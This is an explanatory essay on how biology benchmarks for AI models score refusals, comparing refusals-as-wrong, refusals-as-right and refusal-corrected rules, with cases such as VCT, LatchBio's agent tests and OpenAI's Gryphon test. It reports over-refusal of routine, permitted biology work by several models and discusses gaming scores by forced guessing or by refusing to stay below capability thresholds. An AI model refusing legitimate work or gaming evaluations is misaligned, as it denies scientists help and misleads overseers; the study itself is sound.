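# How biology benchmarks for AI models score refusals

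## What a refusal is and why a benchmark must decide how to score it

A biology capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that measures what an AI model knows about biology and can do with that knowledge. An evaluator gives each question to the model, marks the replies against an answer key and reports the share that are correct. AI companies and outside testers run these benchmarks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know how useful a model would be in a laboratory and how much it could help someone planning harm. Many of the questions sound hazardous, so models often decline to answer them. The evaluator must then decide how to score a question that has no answer to mark, and this choice can change a model's score by tens of percentage points.

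### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was made by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, with the Center for AI Safety and university researchers. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 in text alone. Each question presents a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe, one of the test's makers, describes the usual form, in which a researcher has grown a certain virus in a certain cell type, under known conditions and for a known time, has some information about the failure, and wants to know the most likely problem.

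SecureBio wanted questions about knowledge that textbooks leave out, so it recruited virologists, 68 of whom wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the areas in which they had declared themselves most competent. They averaged 22.1%, which looks low for people working inside their own specialty. Part of the reason may be the marking, since in SecureBio's multiple-response format a candidate has to select every correct option. SecureBio's own reading is that each answer key records the consensus of a few virologists, and that single experts turned out to be worse than expected at finding that consensus. (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives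 the same 22.1% as a median, for a set of 350 SecureBio questions. SecureBio calls it an average.)

Models passed the baseline some time ago. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in spring 2025, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that later model at about 54%. However, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory procedure from start to finish. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which help from mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall gain in virology-related laboratory work. The trial had limited power to detect a gain because so many participants in both groups failed to complete the workflow.

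### Why models decline such questions

The skill that VCT measures would be about as useful to a weapons project as to a vaccine laboratory. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that appeared with the test, proposes that models by default withhold detailed instructions for manipulating the most dangerous pathogens from unidentified users. Researchers could have the filters lifted by showing that their work is beneficial. Developers have moved in that direction. Chow reports that xAI, after seeing the VCT results, published a framework that raised the possibility of training its model Grok to decline harmful requests and of filtering users' inputs and the model's outputs. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, also suggests that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods that could most readily cause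 mass harm, which would mean declining some questions close to those in the test.

SecureBio left a small portion of virology out of VCT because it judged that material too hazardous, and it says every technique in the test is a standard method used daily in beneficial research. But models also refuse ordinary work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports a test of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work in several steps. The agents received 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

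LatchBio blames the wording. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", which the writers of the hazardous tasks deliberately avoided. LatchBio also cites a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. This seems weaker evidence, because the same correlation would appear if some models were more cautious than others about everything.

### Four ways of not answering

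A refusal is a response, or a block by the provider's software, that withholds the requested answer for safety reasons. To see how refusals differ from behaviours that resemble them, suppose someone asks a harmless question about which methods thieves use most effectively on a particular model of car.

In a **model refusal**, the model declines to answer, perhaps with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In a **provider block**, a filter around the model stops the exchange before or after the model answers, and the user sees a notice from the provider or a reply that breaks off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes the two. A refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text. When one of Anthropic's classifiers (filters that scan a reply as it streams out) stops the reply, the returned data carry the label "refusal". The labelled response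 still counts as a success, so a benchmark script that checks only for errors would miss the block and probably mark the fragment as a wrong answer.

In LatchBio's test, OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A single refusal rate of 44% would therefore mostly measure the filter.

A **safe completion** is a reply that stays general or partial on safety grounds instead of declining outright. A safe completion for the car question would give a broad overview of commonly known methods, without the detail needed to use one. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's policy prescribes this kind of answer. They argue that a yes-or-no decision works poorly for biology because a request may be harmless to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in full. OpenAI therefore trained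 GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a general but useful reply gets more than a bare apology.

Safe completions are sensible in a chatbot but hard to score in a benchmark. VCT questions require a specific diagnosis, and a safe completion can be entirely accurate without giving one. Marshall and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it gives generic information instead of the substance requested, but another evaluator might mark the same reply as a wrong answer.

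An **abstention** is declining to answer because the model is unsure or lacks information, as when it replies that it has no reliable figures for that model of car. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly for any refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: the query cannot be answered as it stands, the model does not know enough, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety. For scoring, it is more useful to limit the word to the first two. *AbstentionBench* (2025) collects questions with too little evidence, false assumptions or no agreed answer, and finds that even leading models often give a definite answer when they should abstain.

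Evaluators should separate abstentions from refusals because the two imply different things about a model's ability. On a test where every question has an answer, "I don't know" is evidence that the model lacks the answer, and the evaluator can reasonably count it as wrong. A model that refuses on safety grounds might know the answer fully or not at all.

The boundary may be less clear inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity for each of the three grounds for declining that Wen and colleagues list. Adding one of these patterns to the model's activity made the model decline more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But changing one pattern also changed how often the model declined on the other two grounds. Safety training may therefore also make a model more hesitant when it is merely unsure, although the experiment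 does not establish this because it changed the models' activity directly instead of training them.

### Three scoring rules

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, and a model answers C correctly and refuses R. The remaining N − C − R count as wrong answers, including abstentions. If, in an invented case, the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, each scoring rule gives a different result.

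| Score | Formula | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals-as-wrong score | C/N | 60/100 = 60% |
| Refusals-as-right score | (C + R)/N | 80/100 = 80% |
| Refusal-corrected score | C/(N − R) | 60/80 = 75% |

The first two scores differ by exactly R/N, which is the refusal rate, here 20 percentage points. The refusal-corrected score always lies between them, or level with one of them. It cannot fall below C/N, because it divides the same C by a smaller number. To see why it cannot rise above (C + R)/N, write *a* for the refusal-corrected score. The model answered N − R questions and got the share *a* of them right, so C = *a*(N − R). Dividing by N and rearranging gives

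*a* = C/N + *a* × R/N.

Since *a* is at most 1, the amount added to C/N is at most R/N. In the invented case the sum is 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 75%. The refusal-corrected score reaches the upper limit only when the model gets every question it answers right, and it sinks to the lower one only when it gets none right. (With no refusals all three scores coincide, and if the model refuses everything, N − R is zero and the refusal-corrected score does not exist.)

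The equation also shows the assumption each rule makes about the refused questions. Refusals-as-wrong gives them no credit, as if the model knew none of the answers. Refusals-as-right gives them full credit. Leaving them out also involves an assumption, because it amounts to crediting them at the rate *a*, as if the model would have done exactly as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered.

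The choice of scoring rule matters little for a model that seldom refuses. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the provider's biology filter switched off and observed no refusals on VCT, so the model scores 52.0% under every rule.

When models refuse more often, the scoring rule can decide which one ranks first. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) tested AI agents on 111 tasks that involved interpreting real experimental data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. Anthropic's Opus 5 led with 50.3% when refusals were left out. When refusals counted as failures, it fell to 42.3%, behind xAI's Grok 4.6 at 44.1%, because it had refused 17% of its attempts and Grok 4.6 only 0.6%. Counting refusals as correct would put Opus 5 well ahead of Grok 4.6 again, at about 59% to 45%.

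### Two meanings of "right"

An evaluator who counts a refusal as right may be crediting the model with knowing the answer or approving of its decision to decline. Both produce the same score, so the 80% in the invented case could mean either that the model may know the answers to as many as 80 questions or that it handled 80 questions acceptably.

OpenAI uses the first sense when it reports a second score that counts refusals and safe completions as successes, to avoid underestimating a model. Benchmarks of conduct use the second sense. BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues built at SecureBio, has 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for a general user and 144 that it should answer. A model earns the point for refusing a prompt in the first set, whether or not it knew the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.4% on that set and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6%, but the difference doesn't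 show that Claude knows more virology.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper behind LatchBio's test, describes a version in which the agent must return ACCEPT or REFUSE with its reasons. On a hazardous task, REFUSE is correct only if at least one reason matches one that a human reviewer assigned. On a routine task, the agent must accept and raise no flags.

A benchmark can credit a refusal as good conduct only if someone has decided beforehand which questions a model should refuse. The "abstention accuracy" formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues counts a refusal alongside the correct answers only if the question was labelled in advance as one to decline. It therefore equals (C + R)/N only when every refused question has that label. In a capability benchmark such as VCT, every question has a substantive correct answer, and declining is never the expected reply. A capability benchmark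 that counts refusals as right is therefore using the first sense, giving the model the benefit of the doubt about its knowledge and no credit for its caution.

Adding the labels afterwards would not be simple, because whether a refusal is appropriate depends partly on who is asking. BioTIER lists pathogen quantification and passaging (growing a virus through successive cultures or hosts) among the topics that a model should discuss with verified scientists but refuse to discuss with the general public. A refusal that is appropriate for a stranger might therefore be an over-refusal (the refusal of a legitimate request) if the person asking is a working virologist.

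### Who reads the score

A safety assessor, in government or at an independent organisation such as SecureBio, wants to know how much a model could help someone do harm if its safeguards failed. SecureBio describes the purpose of such assessment as giving decision-makers the fullest and most reliable information possible. For them, underestimating the model's ability is the more serious mistake. OpenAI similarly runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. Refusals hide the ability the assessor is trying to measure. The assessor can largely avoid this problem if the developer supplies a helpful-only model, which is a version without trained refusals.

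A scientist choosing a tool wants to know how often the model will correctly answer the questions that come up in the laboratory. To that scientist, a refusal is a failure whether it comes from the model or the provider's filter, even if the model could have answered correctly. LatchBio quotes a bioengineer, Patrick Boyle, whose daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 was "one of frustration". A wrong answer may well be worse than a refusal, because it can waste weeks of work before anyone notices, and none of the three formulas reflects that.

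The developer needs to know whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, treats GPT-5.5 Instant as "High" in biology and chemistry and has activated the matching safeguards. The scoring rule affects this decision only when different rules put the model on different sides of the threshold. The invented model is above a 50% threshold under every rule. If the threshold were 70%, the model would be below it when refusals count as wrong and above it under the other two rules, so the developer's choice of rule would determine whether the stronger safeguards apply.

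## Counting refusals as wrong answers

Of the three rules, counting refusals as wrong looks the harshest. The best argument for it starts from the person who uses the model.

### What a user of the product receives

C/N measures the share of questions for which a user gets a correct answer. If a scientist asks a chatbot a hundred questions and gets sixty correct answers, C/N is 60%, whether the other forty were wrong answers or refusals. RareBench, a test in which a model proposes diagnoses from a list of symptoms, gives an extreme example. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 1,115 of the test's 1,122 cases. It ranked the right disease first in four cases, or 0.36%, compared with 27.4% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. A clinic choosing between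 the two models for this job would be right to rely on these scores, even though 0.36% is an absurd measure of Fable 5's diagnostic knowledge.

The argument is stronger for tasks with many steps, because one refusal can waste all the work before it. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers 10,552 runs of Fable 5's successor on biology tasks for agents. Every long-horizon task met with a refusal. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the analysis had begun, typically after about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) of output and four commands. If a filter stopped 2% of steps, independently of one another, an agent would finish a 30-step task about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Real blocks probably cluster more than this, since the agent had opened one particular type of data file in 40% of the runs that stopped midway.

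The rule also keeps the comparison fair in one respect, since every model is scored on the same N questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, uses it so that no system can improve its apparent accuracy by skipping hard items. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks about how readily pathogens spread, using two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). With refusals left out, the model scored 100% in one harness and 58% in the other, because runs in the first harness ended in refusals on tasks that the model attempted and failed in the second. With refusals counted as failures, the scores were 38% and 36%.

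Finally, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which responses are refusals, because an apology, an empty reply and a wrong answer all score zero.

### How published benchmarks treat refusals

Evaluators who don't decide how to score refusals usually end up counting them as wrong answers. Grading software compares each reply with the answer key, and a blank reply scores zero because it doesn't match. Excluding refusals or giving them credit requires extra code to detect them. Blank replies also score zero in fields far from biology. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, including six from Fable 5, and the human markers gave every one zero. *JMed48k* gives zero to refusals, unreadable replies and lost outputs. It also counts some sensible abstentions as incorrect. When the evaluators removed the figure from a question,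 models in the GPT-5 family sometimes left the answer empty and explained that the figure was missing, and these replies scored zero.

Two large biology benchmarks do not mention refusals in their main text. One of them, *LifeSciBench* by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 research tasks that OpenAI built with outside experts. A grader awards points for each item on a task's marking scheme, and a reply passes if it earns 70% of the total. A flat refusal would presumably earn nothing. A safe completion might earn points for its general parts and still fail the task, so the scoring is less all-or-nothing than on a multiple-choice test.

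*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 1,900 tasks, also does not mention refusals. It does warn that GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the necessary file types through its programming interface, which was "artificially deflating" its score on tasks that supplied files. A provider block would lower a score in the same way. Refusals may go unmentioned because the models rarely refused, but readers cannot check this.

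On its public leaderboard for *BioMysteryBench* (2026), Vals AI states that a task scores 0 if a provider's biology filter refuses it. Anthropic developed the test, in which agents analyse biological data to recover facts that the test's makers have removed. On 5 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.11% and GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 79.63%. That gap is four runs out of about 270, so a handful of refusals could change which model leads.

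Wang and colleagues instead leave refusals out of their main score. They argue that a model can show its ability only on questions it attempts, and that counting refusals as wrong would penalise it for its safeguards. They also report the refusals-as-wrong scores in an appendix. Counting refusals as wrong lowers the scores of their 22 combinations of model and harness by 7.0 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from zero to 14.0 points, and moves one version of Opus 4.8 from third place to eleventh. Okonkwo and colleagues also report both scores wherever a model refused often enough to matter.

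When Fable 5 appeared, some general leaderboards had another model answer the questions it refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Anthropic's own apps send questions that trip the safety filter to Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5's place. Through the programming interface, which most evaluators use, the same questions get only a refusal unless the evaluator switches this fallback on. Vals AI switched it on because of the high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) did the same for its Intelligence Index, where the fallback was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. Artificial Analysis kept the fallback on for Fable 5.1 in September.

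A score with fallback combines the work of two models, so it may describe the app well but doesn't show how much Fable 5 contributed. Vals AI therefore publishes a second score that counts any task that needed the fallback as a failure. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), this lowers Fable 5.1's score from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at the command line.

### Knowledge that earns no credit

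Suppose a model would answer a certain question correctly with probability *p*. Answering adds *p*/N to its expected score and refusing adds nothing, so the refusal costs *p*/N. If the model refuses R questions, and would have got them right with average probability *p̄*, the total expected loss is

(R/N) × *p̄*.

Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore lowers a model's score more when the model could have answered more of the refused questions correctly. The score doesn't change if it could have answered none of them, and it falls by the full R/N, the fraction of questions refused, if it could have answered them all.

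Stronger safeguards can increase R without changing what the model knows. This is clearest with a provider block, which leaves the model unchanged. Refusal training is less clear-cut. Okonkwo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that safety tuning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by three to five points compared with its base model, and some of that drop could be a real loss of ability.

Their results show how large the effect can be. They compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. Those last three models each refused at most 0.4% of questions on the three tests below.

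| Test | Fable 5 refusal rate | Refusals-as-wrong score | Refusal-corrected score | Best score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

With refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 comes last of the four models on MedQA and PubMedQA. The refusal-corrected scores don't show whether it would have ranked higher if it had answered every question, since the refused questions may have been harder than the rest. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered 36 incorrectly. All three other models correctly answered the same 215 of these 258 questions. Even if all 36 of Fable 5's wrong answers were among the 215, at least 179 of its refusals (81%) were on questions that the other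 three all got right. Credit for those 179 alone would raise its score to 93.8%. Fable 5 is Anthropic's most capable public model, so it very likely could have answered them correctly.

The evidence that refusals hid Fable 5's ability is weaker on PubMedQA and MedXpertQA Text. All three other models correctly answered 83% of the questions Fable 5 missed on MedQA, but only 35% on PubMedQA and 13% on MedXpertQA Text, so more of the refused questions on those two tests may have been difficult. But MedXpertQA Text does provide some direct evidence of hidden ability, because the records of 39 of the 305 refusals contain substantial clinical reasoning that the filter then blocked.

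The gap is even larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 93.18% with the fallback, which put it second on the leaderboard. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference came from questions that Opus 4.8, an older and generally weaker model, answered correctly, so Fable 5 could presumably have answered most of them too. On the overall Vals Index, the same change lowered the score by only about a fifth of a point because few tasks triggered the filter, so an overall average can hide a large drop in its scientific part.

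### Scoring below a random guess

MedQA questions have four options, so picking letters at random gives an expected score of 25%. A model that refuses every question scores 0%. A model that refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right scores *a*(1 − *r*). Even if all its answers are right (*a* = 1), it scores below random guessing once it refuses more than three-quarters of the questions.

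LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, a test of drug-development analysis, and refused the rest. If refusals count as wrong answers, the model cannot score above 7% on this test, however good its answers are. Yet in individual tasks across the whole set of tests, LatchBio saw it avoid mistakes that Opus 5 made. For example, when both models had to calculate a mutation frequency in mitochondrial DNA, only Fable 5.1 took into account that this DNA is haploid (a single set, whereas most human DNA comes in pairs).

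How much lower a refusal scores than a random guess depends on the question format. If a model must select every correct statement out of five, there are 31 possible non-empty selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. On an open-ended question, a random guess is almost never right. In both formats, a refusal still scores zero, like a wrong answer, but that is barely lower than the average score from random guessing.

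Developers can also game the rule by making a model guess. If a developer replaced each of Fable 5's MedQA refusals with a random letter, the expected score would rise by about 4.4 points, a quarter of the 17.4% that it refused. This would help no users and leave many worse off. *JMed48k* makes it impossible to gain by abstaining, but as a result a wild guess can never score worse than an honest "I don't know". Vals AI observes that models on BioMysteryBench overwhelmingly give confident wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty. The scoring may not have caused this, but it does not discourage it.

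### Reasons to refuse more and reasons to refuse less

When refusals count as wrong answers, they benefit a developer that wants its model to stay below a capability threshold. The hypothetical model that refused 20 of 100 questions fell below a 70% threshold for this reason. Seven refusals would have been enough, since a model that gets 75% of its answers right would then score 69.75%. Even fewer would be enough if the model refused questions it would certainly have answered correctly.

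Differences of this size matter in practice. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary, examines Anthropic's biology results for signs that a new model has reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The gains it lists include increases from 72.5% to 77.6% in bioinformatics and from 67% to 70% in troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and the commentator thinks they are probably too small to trigger CB-2. If a model at that level refused one question in twenty, it would lose three or four points, about as much as these gains.

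None of this requires bad faith. A filter that a company installs for good reasons lowers the score just as much, and the company has little reason to check how many points it lost to refusals. Using this score to decide on safeguards is also circular, because safeguards cause refusals, refusals lower the score, and the low score then suggests that the model doesn't need the safeguards.

The score is still useful to a safety assessor when it is above the threshold. The other two rules can't give a lower score, so the model would be above the threshold under those rules too. The assessor can conclude very little from a score below the threshold without knowing how many questions the model refused.

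A company selling to scientists has the opposite incentive, to reduce refusals. Opus 5 lost first place to Grok 4.6 when Wang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. It could have tied by answering the attempts it refused and getting about one in ten of them right. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reduce refusals, apart from the benchmark score. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Opus 5 addresses many of the concerns users had with Fable 5, including its frequent refusals of benign science questions.

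Scoring with C/N encourages developers to reduce over-refusals, which would be good for science. But it gives a model the same credit for answering a question it should refuse as for answering a harmless one. Wang and colleagues point out that several of their tasks come from dual-use work (research that could serve beneficial or harmful ends), where refusing is sometimes correct. A developer trying to rank first on a leaderboard that uses C/N would gain by removing those correct refusals too.

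### Whether a clear label is enough

A defender of the rule can accept all these objections and still argue that C/N is a valid measure of the deployed system, meaning the model together with the filters and software around it, and was never meant to measure knowledge. This reply seems right for a scientist choosing a tool, but the score's label then has to specify the filters and software as well as the model.

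One model can be part of several deployed systems. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback and 55.56% without it, and a customer could use either version. Refusal rates also depend on the harness. LatchBio found that on its SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Avoiding Pi would not always reduce refusals, because Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

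The label also needs a date, since a provider can change its filters at any time. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, roughly 10 points lower than at its June debut. Mercor names a new cybersecurity filter as the biggest change. The filter flags more harmless coding requests and passes blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. A stricter biology filter could make earlier biology scores out of date in the same way.

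A more serious problem is that a benchmark's questions may not resemble the user's. Artificial Analysis cites Anthropic's statement that the fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, whereas Okonkwo and colleagues met refusals on 17.4% of MedQA and 99.4% of RareBench. These figures can all be accurate, because most sessions are not about medicine. Within biology, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but almost always refused tasks on pathogens. The model would be very useful to a zebrafish laboratory and almost useless to a virology laboratory, so an average over both kinds of task would mislead both. A laboratory needs the score on questions like its own to predict what its staff will receive.

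Readers also tend to overlook labels. Someone who sees 79.7% for Fable 5 next to 95.0% for Opus 4.8 in a table of MedQA results will probably conclude that the newer model knows less medicine, even if a footnote explains the scoring. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that a single accuracy figure would rank Fable 5 below its predecessors on tests where it does at least as well when it answers. Printing the number of refusals in the next column would prevent most of this confusion and take the evaluator very little effort.

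Even a perfect label would not be enough for a safety assessor, because a deployed-system score covers the model and its filter together, and the assessor wants to know about the model without the filter.

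## Counting refusals as right answers

An assessor who cannot test a model with its refusals turned off can still avoid mistaking them for ignorance by counting each refusal as a right answer. This gives the refusals-as-right score, (C + R)/N. OpenAI reports a version of this score alongside the ordinary score for one of its biology tests.

### The test that OpenAI scores twice

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's safety and abilities, with each major release. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, includes a multiple-choice test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Some questions ask for tacit knowledge, which a person could get only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern troubleshooting, and OpenAI intends them to be obscure to anyone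 who hasn't tried the protocol. The questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI has never published them, so they should not be in models' training data. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI describes the test as 60 questions with four options each, so each question is worth about 1.7 percentage points.

Models sometimes respond to these questions with a refusal or a safe completion, so OpenAI reports both the original score and a second score that counts every refusal and safe completion as a success. The original score probably counts refusals as wrong, although OpenAI describes it as "excluding" refusals, which could mean that refused questions are left out of the total.

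OpenAI compares both scores with a "consensus expert baseline" of 80%, based on the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-5.5 Instant is below 80% on the first score and just above it on the second. Most individual experts would also score below 80%. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the 80th-percentile expert with a PhD scores 63%.

### From one score to two

In mid-2025 OpenAI gave one score for this test. In the July card for ChatGPT agent (a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks), OpenAI reported that every tested model scored above 63% and none scored above 80%. The GPT-5 card repeated both statements in August. Neither card mentions refusals in describing the test.

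OpenAI was reporting the second score by the time of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which got 65% on the original score and 83.8% with refusals credited. OpenAI does not explain why it added it. One possible reason is that OpenAI began testing models with their refusals intact, which would make a second score more useful. The GPT-5 card lists extra training to create a helpful-only model among the methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The corresponding sentence in the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, which also scores the Gryphon test both ways, lists only prompting and scaffolding (supporting software).

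The table collects the results that OpenAI states in its text. A dash means that the text gives no figure.

| Model | Date of card | Original score | Refusals and safe completions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | between 63% and 80% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | before April 2026 | 65% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 78.3% | above 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 81.67% | – |
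| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | below 80% | just above 80% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | 81.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | – | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (updated) | August 2026 | – | 82.97% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from later cards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the 78.3%, and OpenAI notes in the July card that Terra's 84.1% is lower than GPT-5.5's result.

The Rosalind card has no entry for tacit knowledge, but its "Biorisk knowledge" test is evidently the same test under a new name, because the description is almost identical and includes the collaboration with Gryphon. OpenAI gives only one score for it and explains neither the new name nor the single score. A second score might have added little, because OpenAI trained Rosalind, a version of GPT-5.5 for approved research organisations, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model should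 still refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI resumed double scoring with GPT-5.6 in July and continued it in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Both cards compare the score that counts refusals as right answers with the 80% threshold, which in effect makes it the deciding score.

OpenAI describes this method only for the Gryphon test, not for the other three tests it uses for the same capability threshold. Counting refusals as right answers would probably change little for one of those three, the virology questions from SecureBio. SecureBio found refusals "rare or absent" when it gave GPT-5 its question-and-answer tests, including VCT.

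### The case for assuming the model knew

A developer that wrongly decides its model is harmless may release it without safeguards, and someone could then use it to help start an outbreak. A developer that makes the opposite mistake pays for safeguards it didn't need and frustrates some scientists. If the first mistake is far worse, the developer should add safeguards without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous.

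A little algebra shows how much evidence is enough. Let *q* be the probability that the model is above the capability threshold, *M* the cost of missing this, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, which is the same as *q* > *F*/(*M* + *F*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%.

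Refusals fit this argument well because developers aim safety training at hazardous material, so the questions a model refuses are often the ones that an assessor of hazardous knowledge most wants answered. A model that withholds an answer in a test may also give it to someone who asks differently. OpenAI found that, on the hardest artificial prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant's training alone prevented replies that broke its biology rules only 48% of the time. Adding automated monitors raised the figure to 92%. An assessor who took refusals as evidence of ignorance would be relying on training that failed about half the time on those prompts.

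Counting refusals as right also prevents a developer from keeping a model under a threshold by making it refuse, as is possible when refusals count as wrong, because a refusal never lowers the score. A model that scores below the threshold under this rule also scores below it under the other two, so the assessor can rule out the ability as far as that test goes.

The argument is sound for deciding whether to use safeguards but weaker for counting refusals as right answers. Under the inequality, a modest probability is enough to justify the safeguards, but that doesn't make it likely that the model knew every answer it withheld. If *q* were only 2%, the same inequality would no longer justify them.

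OpenAI had already shown that a developer can be cautious in classifying a model without changing its score. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as "High" in biology although neither beat 80% on the Gryphon test. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. For ChatGPT agent, it reasoned that several small gains could together push a model over the threshold. Because the scores still recorded only what the models answered, readers could see how much of the decision rested on evidence and how much on caution. That is harder when the score itself includes a precautionary assumption.

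### Bounds on the missing answers

Statisticians face a similar problem when people don't reply to a survey. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether they voted, and 60 say yes, 20 say no and 20 don't reply. If none of the silent 20 voted, turnout was 60%. If they all did, it was 80%. The pollster can be sure that turnout in the group was in that range without assuming anything about why people didn't reply. The economist Charles Manski is well known for developing this approach, called worst-case bounds.

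Refused questions are like the missing replies. If the model would have got a share *p̄* of them right, its score with every question answered would be

C/N + *p̄* × R/N.

Since *p̄* lies between 0 and 1, this full-answer score lies between C/N and (C + R)/N. If the evaluator has identified every refusal, counting refusals as wrong gives the low end of this range and counting them as right gives the high end. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the range is 65% to 83.8%.

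The width of the range is R/N, the refusal rate, so a longer test doesn't narrow it. Ten times as many questions would reduce the random error in each score, but a model that refused 18.8% of them would still have a range 18.8 points wide. Only an assumption or new evidence can narrow it. On the Gryphon test, one could assume that GPT-5.4 Thinking would do at least as well as random guessing on the questions it refused. With four options per question, it would get at least 25% of those right, which raises the lower end of its range from 65% to 69.7%. Even this mild assumption could be wrong, because well-written wrong options can lower a model's score below chance.

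Counting refusals as right gives an upper limit only on what the model would have scored on the same test under the same conditions. OpenAI warns that its evaluations give a lower bound on ability, since better prompts or further training could bring out more. A determined user might therefore get more from the model than even this score suggests.

### How refusing raises the score

A model that refuses every question scores 100% under this rule, whatever it knows. If a model has probability *p* of getting one of N questions right, answering it adds *p*/N to the model's expected score, while refusing adds 1/N. Each refusal therefore raises the expected score by (1 − *p*)/N, so refusals inflate the score most on the questions the model is least likely to get right.

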